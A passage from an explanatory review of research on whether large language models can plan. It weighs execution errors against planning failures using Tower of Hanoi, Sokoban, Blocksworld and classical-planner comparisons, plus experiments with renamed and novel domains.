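Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that letting a model use tools would show nothing about its own reasoning, just as a calculator would defeat the purpose of an arithmetic exam. This is a good reason not to treat the program as evidence of planning. But the execution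 view requires only that the models had a correct method, wherever it came from, and the programs are evidence that they did.

Lawsen later partly disowned the comment. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces a passage in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" that readers had taken for serious research. The Decoder also reported that it was a joke full of errors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, seized on this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* and concluded that Apple's findings still look basically correct. The comment's objections about River Crossing and the Blocks World prompt can be valid even if Lawsen meant it as a joke, but its argument about output limits fails because the numbers don't support it.

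### The temperature-zero test

Shojaee and colleagues also respond to the claim that the models failed because of random choices over long answers. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at zero, failing the Tower of Hanoi from 8 disks onwards, compared with 9 at the usual temperature, and Blocks World from 4 blocks, compared with 30.

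This shows that random choice of tokens wasn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulating errors. A model can miscalculate where a disk is without any randomness, just as a program with a bug gives the same wrong answer every time. The formula p^L describes how often steps go wrong, but not why.

The test also has fewer distinct problems than it appears to. These puzzles have just one instance at each size, because the start and the goal are always the same. At temperature zero, repeated attempts at one instance should be nearly identical, so they add little evidence beyond the first. A generator that drew random starting positions would have avoided this weakness and reduced contamination, since the standard Tower of Hanoi and its solution are widely available online. Shojaee and colleagues say that their puzzles avoid contamination, but they also suggest that models may do worse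 on River Crossing because they saw fewer large examples of it in training.

### Shorter stages and a bigger boat

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test the argument about output limits, they split the Tower of Hanoi into stages. The model wrote only the next few moves, and a new prompt then continued from the resulting position. With ten trials at each size, success still fell as disks were added and was poor from about 8 disks, so the length of the answer can't have been the whole problem. However, the stages may have added a new difficulty, because a model that starts in the middle has to work out how far it has got in the routine.

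In another test, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. This worked worse, with problems starting at 4 disks. The pair went back and forth without ever finishing. It is hard to attribute this to accumulated execution errors, since the moves were mostly legal but the models had lost track of the goal.

Their River Crossing results separate length from difficulty better than anything in the original study. They used only solvable instances, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This instance takes 197 crossings, but a simple routine solves it. Two pairs row over, then one pair rows back to fetch another. Nobody ever leaves their own agent, so the routine never breaks a rule. Gemini had the most trouble and wrote the most tokens with only 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three, where the solver has to split up pairs and few crossings are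 safe.

Gemini did better on the 197 crossings than on the tasks where it had to choose carefully and failed, which suggests that length was not the main obstacle. But it also failed the Tower of Hanoi at 8 disks, where no choice is necessary. The routine for 100 pairs requires keeping track of little more than who crosses next, whereas the Tower of Hanoi requires keeping track of every disk's position. How much a model has to keep track of may therefore matter more than the number of steps.

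### Running totals with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure execution without planning. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The words served as the plan, so the model never had to decide what to do next. For example, if "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct totals after each word are 88, 57 and −7.

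With one word per turn and no reasoning allowed, all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy began near 100% and fell as the task went on, though a constant accuracy of about 95.5% would have produced the same result by turn 15. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though the task requires no knowledge beyond the dictionary in the prompt.

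The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers over long conversations when each skill was tested separately. They did somewhat worse at adding each new number to a running total, and worst when they also had to look up the numbers. Their weakness was in keeping a changing quantity correct while doing something else.

Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations for the falling accuracy. The length of the conversation might have lowered accuracy by itself, or the models' earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely. They rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was right, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

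They call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. One error therefore makes the next more likely, contrary to the assumption that errors are independent.

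For versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the text they are given. The system also deleted old reasoning traces, and the models didn't refer to their earlier answers in new ones, which may have helped. Asking models to check themselves worked less well. It helped Google's Gemma models at first, but the checks soon filled the context window, and the Qwen models made new mistakes while checking.

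In another version, the model received many words at once and gave only the final total. Without writing out any working, even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than about six words. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, managed over 100. The table shows the longest list that four reasoning models of 2025 could add up with at least 80% accuracy, and the error rate that this implies if errors are independent:

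| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

A model can add numbers in any order, so this version doesn't strictly require one step after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried a similar task in which the model multiplies small matrices, where the order matters. The pattern was the same. No model could multiply even two matrices without writing out intermediate steps, and reasoning helped considerably.

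These experiments show that execution can fail even when planning does not, and that such failures can look like an inability to reason. They can't show how many failures in real planning tasks have this cause. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's study must have known the right plan because they followed it correctly for many steps. This argument is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, but not for River Crossing, where the models went wrong almost at once. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of AI agents' failed runs on three more realistic tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They admit that such judgements are subjective.

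### Counting squares in a corridor

The one-box Sokoban corridors from early 2026 are probably closer to a test of counting than of long-distance planning, since the whole solution consists of repeating one move the right number of times. Monti and colleagues used 20 corridor lengths, from 5 to 100 squares in steps of 5, and turned each corridor in four directions, which gave 80 maps. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss 120B tried each map eight times. Only an exact match with the shortest solution counted, so an attempt with one move too many or too few failed completely.

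All three models did fairly well on short corridors but failed almost completely on long ones, with the drop beginning at around 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest in their abstract that this reveals a fundamental limit on planning ahead. In the body of the paper, they give the more modest explanation that the models miscount the squares. If a model has a small chance of losing count at each square, its chance of getting the length right falls exponentially with the length of the corridor, as in the formula p^L. The map is a line of identical symbols, which language models are known to be bad at counting.

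A second experiment makes a much stronger case that the difficulty lies in counting. Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe each corridor in PDDL, then used a classical planner to find the moves. The model no longer had to plan, yet its results improved only slightly. In 320 attempts, the planner rejected only seven descriptions for faulty notation. Most errors came from valid descriptions with the wrong corridor length. The model also did worse on vertical corridors, where each square is on a new line of text, than on horizontal ones, which would also be odd if the difficulty lay in planning.

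The settings probably lowered the scores as well. The OpenAI models ran at medium reasoning effort, and no model could write more than 32,768 tokens, half the limit in Apple's study. In long corridors the models often reached this limit because they kept repeating the same move or thought. More reasoning effort might have prevented these loops, though a higher limit might not have helped a model already stuck in one. GPT-5-mini also did unexpectedly well at a length of 50, which the counting explanation doesn't predict. Monti and colleagues guess that it had memorised something, but they couldn't check.

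The models wrote longer traces as the corridors grew, whether or not they got the answer right, whereas Shojaee and colleagues had reported shrinking traces. Reasoning models therefore don't always shorten their reasoning as tasks get longer, and the shorter traces on Apple's puzzles may have been due more to those puzzles or those models than to a general limit.

### More reliable steps or better choices

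If slips are the main problem, researchers should be able to help a model complete longer tasks by making each step more reliable, without improving its plans. A simple way to do this is voting, such as having the model answer each step three times and taking the majority. If a single answer is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, at least two of the three answers will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the length at which half of all runs succeed rises from 69 steps to about 2,300.

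*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task by dividing it into small parts, checking for errors in each part and voting. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint for files, in 196 tool calls. Each call depended on the ones before, so a single wrong bit would have made the result wrong. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by sampling each small calculation several times, and they present the result as evidence against the pessimistic reading of p^L. But the result is still consistent with the formula, because repeated sampling raises p.

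Voting can't remove mistakes that a model makes consistently. Sinha and colleagues found that it barely helped on their running-total task, even when the votes used as many tokens as written reasoning would have. *LEAD* (2026) concludes that models need to break long tasks into parts to stay reliable, and notes that in many such tasks the plan is trivial or given. In Sokoban, working out how to divide the task may be the main difficulty.

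Later work also supports the idea that keeping track is the weak point. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model did a series of trivial steps, reading and updating a written counter at each one. Inserting extra blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than the work on the individual items.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues the opposite. In tasks with fixed rules and no uncertainty, it finds that models go wrong early by choosing what looks best at the moment, then rarely recover. Early mistakes alone don't prove that planning is at fault. Even if the error rate is the same at every step, the first mistake is more likely to come at step 1 than at any particular later step, because a later mistake is the first only if every earlier step was correct.

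The effect of changing the decision method is better evidence. When the system looked several steps ahead and compared whole courses of action before choosing, it stayed on a correct path for much longer and often recovered from errors, including early ones. Scoring one step at a time did not achieve this, even when the system kept several candidate plans. Looking ahead changes which step a system chooses, so it would do little for a model that had chosen the right step and then lost count.

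## The view that current models can plan

Most of the evidence for the other two views comes from tasks that models failed, but by late 2025 some models were solving instances far larger than any in *PlanBench*. In the first version of a study by Corrêa and colleagues, published that November, GPT-5 roughly matched the classical planner LAMA. The revised version of May 2026 added newer models from Google, one of which, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved more instances than any of the planners. Corrêa and Seipp had helped build the best of those planners, Scorpion Maidu, so they had little reason to make the planners look weak.

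### 360 new instances

The study uses eight of the ten domains from the 2023 Learning Track, with 45 new instances of each. The instances cover the same range of sizes as in the competition, with up to 470 elevator passengers, 477 blocks or 78 Sokoban boxes. The models are unlikely to have seen these instances in training, although the domains are public.

Each prompt contained the domain and the instance in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt, could not use tools, and had to write out a complete plan for VAL to check. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per instance. Valid plans of any length counted.

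The researchers then replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings and repeated the test. The change makes no difference to the planners. The table shows how many of the 45 instances in each domain the planners and two of the models solved. DecStar won the 2023 speed contest, and Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing contest.

| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
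|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
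| Total (of 360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 152 | 231 |

OpenAI's models improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 instances, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, solved 205. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161 and DeepSeek-R1 157.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 instances is small for a test with one attempt per instance. When random names replaced the ordinary ones, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld instances and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner instances. Random names can't make a task inherently easier, so differences of this size may be mostly luck. The lead also depends heavily on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was 36 instances ahead of Scorpion Maidu. It was 25 behind in the other six domains combined. A portfolio that used the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253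 instances. It seems fairer to call the result a tie than a win, though a tie is still remarkable for a program not designed as a planner.

### Seeing through the disguise

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the original names and 14 fewer with random names. The drop was 30 tasks for Gemini 3 Pro, 53 for GPT-5 and 64 for DeepSeek-R1, about two fifths of DeepSeek-R1's total. GPT-4.1 solved no tasks with random names. The best models therefore show only a modest drop, whereas Valmeekam and colleagues found that performance collapsed in earlier models.

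In the disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In its reasoning traces on Sokoban, for example, it identified the game from the grid and the objects to be pushed. Corrêa and colleagues accept that earlier exposure to similar tasks may have helped in the four domains it recognised.

Gemini evidently doesn't need to identify a domain to solve it, because it lost only 7 of 141 successes in the four domains it didn't recognise, compared with a net 7 of 104 in the domains it did. But it could still have reused a familiar routine without naming the domain, or named it in reasoning that the researchers couldn't see. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* points out that Google's public interface provides only a summary of the reasoning.

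### Very long plans

Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 wrote one in Miconic with 1,729. At 99.9% accuracy per action, a plan of that length would be valid only about 18% of the time, so GPT-5's accuracy per action was probably higher than 99.9%, at least on this kind of task.

The plan was also longer than necessary. LAMA solved every Miconic instance in at most 1,438 actions, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 actions longer than LAMA's for the same instance. An elevator that fetches passengers one at a time needs up to four actions for each (go to the passenger, let them in, go to their floor, let them out), or at most 1,880 actions for 470 passengers. GPT-5 may have used a routine like this, though the plan's length alone isn't enough to confirm it.

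People sometimes overstate these results. The largest Blocksworld instance in the set, solved or not, has 477 blocks, and LAMA's longest plan in that domain has 1,194 actions. *Analysis of Optimality* wrongly presents these figures as the size of the largest instance the models solved and the length of the plans they wrote.

### Finding a routine or searching for a plan

The models did best in domains where one short routine repeats. In Spanner, they had to pick up enough spanners on the way to the gate to tighten the nuts there. In Childsnack, where some of the children being served sandwiches have allergies, they could make the allergy-safe sandwiches first, to save the special ingredients for them, and then carry everything to the tables. Both routines work for any number of nuts or children. The planners don't search for routines, and Spanner is known to mislead LAMA's estimate of the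 distance to the goal, so the models' lead in Spanner is partly due to a weakness in the planners.

Rovers and Miconic also have simple strategies, but the models trailed badly in Rovers and clearly in Miconic. In Rovers, several vehicles with different equipment have to collect samples, take pictures and send back data, so the solver must track much more than in Spanner, and the plans are long. These failures fit the execution view, though Corrêa and colleagues didn't analyse where the failed plans went wrong.

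Sokoban is the only one of the eight domains without a routine. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 instances there, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Sokoban also stood out in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026), which tested planners that learn from small instances of a domain. They solved all 90 of the competition's test instances in each of the nine other domains, but only 40 to 42 in Sokoban, about the same as LAMA. LAMA solved 69 instances in Ferry and 89 in Satellite, the two domains that Corrêa and colleagues left out, so including them might well have helped the classical planners.

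A high total on these domains is therefore mostly evidence that a model can find and apply routines. Current models can find them. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for each of 13 domains. In ten domains, the first version solved all the tasks set aside for debugging, and the other three needed only one round of corrections.

Whether this counts as planning depends on where the routine comes from. A model that reads unfamiliar rules, sees that each spanner works only once and concludes that it must collect enough of them before reaching the gate is planning in any useful sense, even if the rest of the task is repetition, whereas one that remembers the routine from a paper about Spanner is only retrieving it. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 44 of 45 disguised Spanner tasks with no sign that it recognised the domain, which is probably the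 best evidence in the study that it worked the routine out. The result is weak evidence of how well it would do where it has to compare many possible courses of action.

### Cost and shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not account for computing resources. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved instances within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, and the language models use far more time and energy than the planners even when they solve as many instances.

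The study also accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible, and that they know of no purely generative method that guarantees a shortest plan. One way to get that guarantee is to have a planner do the search. In *LeanPlan* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol writes estimates of the distance to the goal and proves that they are never too high, which allows a planner to find provably shortest plans.

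*Analysis of Optimality*, from Google DeepMind in April 2026, is more optimistic about models working alone. It tests Gemini 3 Pro on towers of blocks with three difficulty parameters: the number of towers, their height, and the number of goal blocks to be stacked in a particular order. One small instance has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to have block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3 and three are on top of block 16. Moving these ten to the table takes 20 actions, and putting block 3 on block 16 takes two more. With k goal blocks, all in different towers, the shortest plan has

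2 × (total number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2(k − 1)

actions. This formula saves the researchers from having to run a planner to find the shortest length.

They also rewrote the instances as an abstract graph task. Blocks become nodes, the table becomes a root node, and the hand becomes a "transfer node" that can hold one other node at a time. The solver detaches and attaches nodes instead of moving blocks, but the shortest plans are the same. These were the results, with the number of shortest plans in brackets:

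| Set | What increases | Instances | Gemini, blocks | Gemini, graph | LAMA, valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | height of 12 towers, with one goal block | 48 | 13 (13) | 14 (14) | 2 |
| Harvest | number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 (9) | 13 (5) | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | towers, height and goal blocks | 33 | 16 (16) | 14 (14) | 7 |
| Interleaved Harvest | number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 (5) | – | 10 |

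The paper says that models track the optimal length "with near-perfect precision". This is true of High Towers and the Grand Challenge, where every valid plan was a shortest one, but not of Harvest. The longest valid plans in the first two had 619 actions with blocks and 1,284 in the graph version. In Harvest with 34 towers, for instance, Gemini used 456 actions where 268 would have been enough. The main text puts the success rate at about 58% in both Harvest sets, but the detailed results give 33% and 36%.

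Success was also erratic. In the graph version of the Grand Challenge, Gemini failed the smallest instance, which needs 22 actions, but solved the largest.

The comparison with classical planners is less fair than the one by Corrêa and colleagues, because the planners had only 60 seconds. LAMA starts by listing the actions that might be possible. It first failed in High Towers with 12 towers of about 50 blocks, where there are over 350,000 ways to put one block on another. LAMA may have run out of time before it began to search, even though the task was only to dig out one block.

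These instances are also much easier than optimal planning in general. In the three main sets, no two goal blocks share a tower, so the solver never encounters the deadlocks that make shortest plans NP-hard to find. It can clear the goal blocks one by one and stack them in order. This still requires more reasoning than putting every block on the table, because the solver must identify from a shuffled list of facts which blocks are in the way and move only those.

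With two goal blocks per tower, an efficient solver sometimes has to move a goal block straight to the new tower while digging for another. Gemini found a shortest plan for only five of these 50 instances, and its other valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. The researchers conclude that it resorted to a less efficient way of clearing the towers. Gemini also wrote about 47 tokens for each action in the shortest plan, whichever difficulty parameter the researchers raised, which suggests that it followed a routine. A solver that compared many alternatives would probably have needed more tokens per action as the number of choices grew.

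### Models released since May 2026

Tests of newer models show the same gap between reaching a goal and reaching it efficiently. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used a 4 × 4 board with numbered tiles and one blank square, on which a move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. Some boards also had one to three squares that nothing could enter. They asked seven models for a shortest plan, in one response and without tools. The main set had 320 boards with shortest plans of 10 to 40 moves, and a harder set had 80 boards with shortest plans of 50 or 60. Each model tried every board three times:

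| Model | Reached the goal, 10–40 moves | Found a shortest plan, 10–40 moves | Average extra moves, 10–40 moves | Reached the goal, 50–60 moves | Average extra moves, 50–60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 | 100% | 70.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 | 100% | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 | 100% | 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 | 67.1% | 188.5 |
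| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 | 64.2% | 182.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 | 10.0% | 129.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 | 11.7% | 144.6 |

The averages leave out failed attempts, which partly explains why the two weakest models seem to waste fewer moves than the two above them. But the two weakest models' successful plans also contained fewer unnecessary moves at every length in the main set. The three strongest models never failed, but on the harder set their plans were more than twice as long as necessary.

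Cheng and Ling made each board by starting from the goal and choosing only moves that took a tile further from its final square. Every board therefore has a shortest plan in which each move brings a tile closer to its final square. Most sliding puzzles have no such plan, which makes the models' extra moves more surprising. People often solve sliding puzzles one row at a time, a method that always works but wastes moves. The strongest models' results look as if they came from a similar method, though Cheng and Ling didn't examine how the models reached their answers.

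Models have done worse on large mazes. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find a shortest path through 30 × 30 mazes. In April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 26% of 50 mazes, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 12%, at a cost of 12 to 60 cents per maze. The most common failure was a path that reached the goal but was too long. Almost as often, the model returned a badly formed grid, usually with a row of 29 characters instead of 30. That is a copying error, so the scores understate how well the models can find a path.

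Sokoban, with its dead ends, remains the most informative of these tests. For *Lost in the Grid* (2026), Zhang, Tan and colleagues generated 225 levels with one to three boxes. The solutions took 2 to 67 moves, with a median of 19, so these levels are far smaller than the hardest ones in the Learning Track. When given each level as text and asked for the whole plan at once, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 66.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 80.0%. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 77.3% with one box to 53.3% with three. In 2024, o1-preview solved 12.7% of a different set of small levels.

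Zhang and colleagues also let the models make up to three moves at a time and then look at the new position, which removes most of the need to track the boxes over a long plan. GPT-6.1 Sol improved to 85.3%, so many of its earlier failures were probably errors in execution. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved only to 84.0%. Across both models, and levels shown as text or pictures, 140 attempts still failed, and 131 of those ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. Both models were almost perfect at predicting the result of a single move, but they still misjudged which pushes would make a level unsolvable. A search program can identify those pushes reliably on levels this small.

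## Whether success survives new names, new instances and new domains

Zhang and colleagues generated new Sokoban levels, but the game has been public for decades, as have most of the domains in which models have done well. A new instance of a familiar puzzle is therefore a weaker test than it seems, and its strength depends on what else about it is new.

### Four levels of novelty

A test task can differ from a model's training data in its arrangement of objects, its names, its size or its rules:

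| What is new | Example | What success rules out | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | another random arrangement of ten blocks | copying a stored plan, unless the domain has very few instances | a routine or a set of typical plans learned for this domain |
| Names | "attack" in place of "pick up" | dependence on words such as "block" and "unstack" | recognising the domain from its structure |
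| Size range | 100 blocks after training on at most 10 | patterns that only fit plans of a certain length | repeating a known routine more often |
| Rules | facts and actions from no public domain | knowing the domain in advance | a hidden likeness to a known domain, or a task too easy to need planning |

One test can combine several of these changes. The obfuscated instances from Corrêa and colleagues had new names and new arrangements, and some were very large, but their rules still came from eight public domains.

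*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) takes an intermediate step by adding constraints to known domains such as Blocksworld. A constraint can make a routine fail while everything else stays familiar. For example, putting every block on the table doesn't work if the table has room for only three stacks.

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) found that success fell sharply from new plans to new problems to new domains. It trains a model to predict the state that follows an action, and counts a success if the right state is among the model's five best guesses. The model succeeded 99.7% of the time on new plans for problems it had trained on, 54.6% on new problems in a domain it knew, and 6.6% in a new domain, where guessing would give about 3.9%. A single model trained on all nine domains scored 37.2% on new problems, well below the models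 that specialised in one domain.

### Renaming with the structure held fixed

The renaming experiment by Debnath and colleagues used the same 40 Blocksworld instances throughout, so it isolates the effect of names. Success fell as meaningless strings replaced a growing share of them:

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| 25% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| 50% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
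| 75% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| 100% | 16 of 40 (40.0%) |

The model never declined to answer. It wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions failed.

The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2024. It could write at most 2,048 tokens and was instructed to return only the plan. The instances were also small, drawn from a set with two to eight blocks and shortest plans of at most ten actions.

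Forty instances is also a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows are 52–80% and 26–55%, though reusing the same instances probably makes the comparison more reliable than these intervals suggest. In a separate test on two unrelated sets of instances, the same model did slightly better on Mystery Blocksworld (35%) than on ordinary Blocksworld (30%). Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for this. The difference may be due to chance, and it shows why comparing renamed tasks requires matched instances.

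The experiment is good evidence that names alone can change a model's success rate, but the size of the drop probably doesn't generalize to frontier models, about which Debnath and colleagues make no claim. Qwen lost 11 of its 27 successes under complete renaming, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a net 14 of 245 on much larger instances and was allowed a far longer reasoning trace.

The correlation of 0.93 in the same paper is between the delete-relaxation estimate h_add and the length of the shortest plan, and doesn't involve the model's success. Renaming doesn't change h_add, so h_add could not have predicted the drop.

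Even as a measure of plan length, the correlation covers only the easier instances. Debnath and colleagues found the shortest plans by breadth-first search, which tries all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on. They left out any instance that needed more than 12 actions or 5,000 search nodes, which removed 37% of the Blocksworld instances. They also used a simpler version of h_add than the usual one, adding up the number of rounds of relaxed actions needed for each goal fact to appear. In Logistics, just counting the unmet goals ranked the instances equally well.

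### Why new names do two things at once

New names remove clues, but they can also make a task harder to read. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 sets of alternative names for Blocksworld, including these:

| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast |
| release | grasp | separate | combine |
| open | close | connect | disconnect |
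| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm |

The English words "release" and "grasp" mean nearly the opposite of what the actions do, while "connect" and "disconnect" come close to describing them. The random strings are neutral, but they are harder to copy and easier to confuse with one another.

The harm done by new names depends on the model as well as the names. *EvoPlan* (2026) found that misleading English words made the hardest version of the tasks for a planning system built around Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They also lengthened the model's reasoning, so the system needed a larger token budget to do well. GPT-4 and o1-preview, by contrast, had done worse on random strings than on the misleading words of Mystery Blocksworld. The loss of clues doesn't explain this difference by itself, since misleading words and nonsense would then do about equal harm.

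*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) finds names that especially hurt planning performance, even in reasoning models. On one of its tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 60% of the time with such names. When asked to translate the domain back into ordinary words, it recovered most of the meanings and its success rose to 98%. Translation worked less well in Blocksworld, though o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 could still mostly do it.

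This result shows that a model can often work out the domain from its rules. It doesn't prove that the unfamiliar names only made the task harder to read, because translation also brings back the familiar words, which would help a model that retrieves plans.

Blocksworld's rules identify it almost as well as its name does, because few other domains have the same pattern. It has one kind of fact about a pair of objects (one is on the other), three about single objects, and one about no object (the hand is empty). Its four actions form two pairs, and the actions in each pair undo each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro used patterns like this to recognise some of the disguised domains it was given.

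The graph version of Blocksworld in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* disguises the task better than new names do. But its actions correspond one to one with those of Blocksworld, so a model that recognized the correspondence could still use familiar strategies, such as unstacking whatever covers a block.

The training data certainly contain the structure of Blocksworld. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues note in *ALPSBench* that chatbots now often write out the whole domain without being asked. They call renaming "costuming" and don't accept it as a way to make a new domain.

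### Larger instances than in training

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trains language models on Blocksworld and tests them on larger instances, with 6 to 10 blocks. Models trained on sequences of random legal actions never reached a goal on the larger instances, but generating the sequences differently changed the result considerably.

The study left out models trained to write down the state after every action, because the larger instances made their answers about two and a half times as long, and any failure might have been due to that length. The same problem affects most tests on larger instances, because a model that has learned a routine can still make mistakes while carrying it out.

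### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 solved instances from ten competition domains and used them to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then tested it on 1,000 new instances from those domains and 500 from two domains with new rules, Rover and Briefcase.

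They also trained three variants. They trained and tested the first on arbitrary names, such as a_0 and p_3, drawn afresh for each instance. The second wrote its plans without time stamps and brackets. The third started from an early version of the second and continued with reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely. The validator VAL checked each attempt, and the model received a reward of 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a well-formed plan that missed the goal, and −0.1 for a failed precondition.

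| Training | Ten familiar domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Two new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 82.9% | 90% | 98% | 0% |
| Arbitrary names | 71.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Compact format | 72.2% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Compact format, then VAL rewards | 78.1% | 92% | 98% | 0% |

The second row is the most relevant to the dispute about obfuscation. The names changed every time, so this model couldn't have used them. It solved all 100 Blocksworld instances but none of the 500 instances with new rules. The most likely explanation is that it had learned to recognise ten structures and apply what it knew about each. A model can evidently handle arbitrary names without being able to plan from unfamiliar rules.

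When the models failed in the new domains, they still wrote correct PDDL and seldom broke a precondition. They either kept returning to earlier states or took other actions that brought them no closer to the goal.

Each domain score comes from a single training run, so the scores should be read with some caution. With ordinary names, the Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% to 90% after successive passes through the data, so the 4% in the compact format may be partly bad luck. The zeros in the last column are much more reliable. But the model has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Belcamino and colleagues accept that transfer might need a larger model or many more than ten domains. We can't infer from their result what a frontier model would do.

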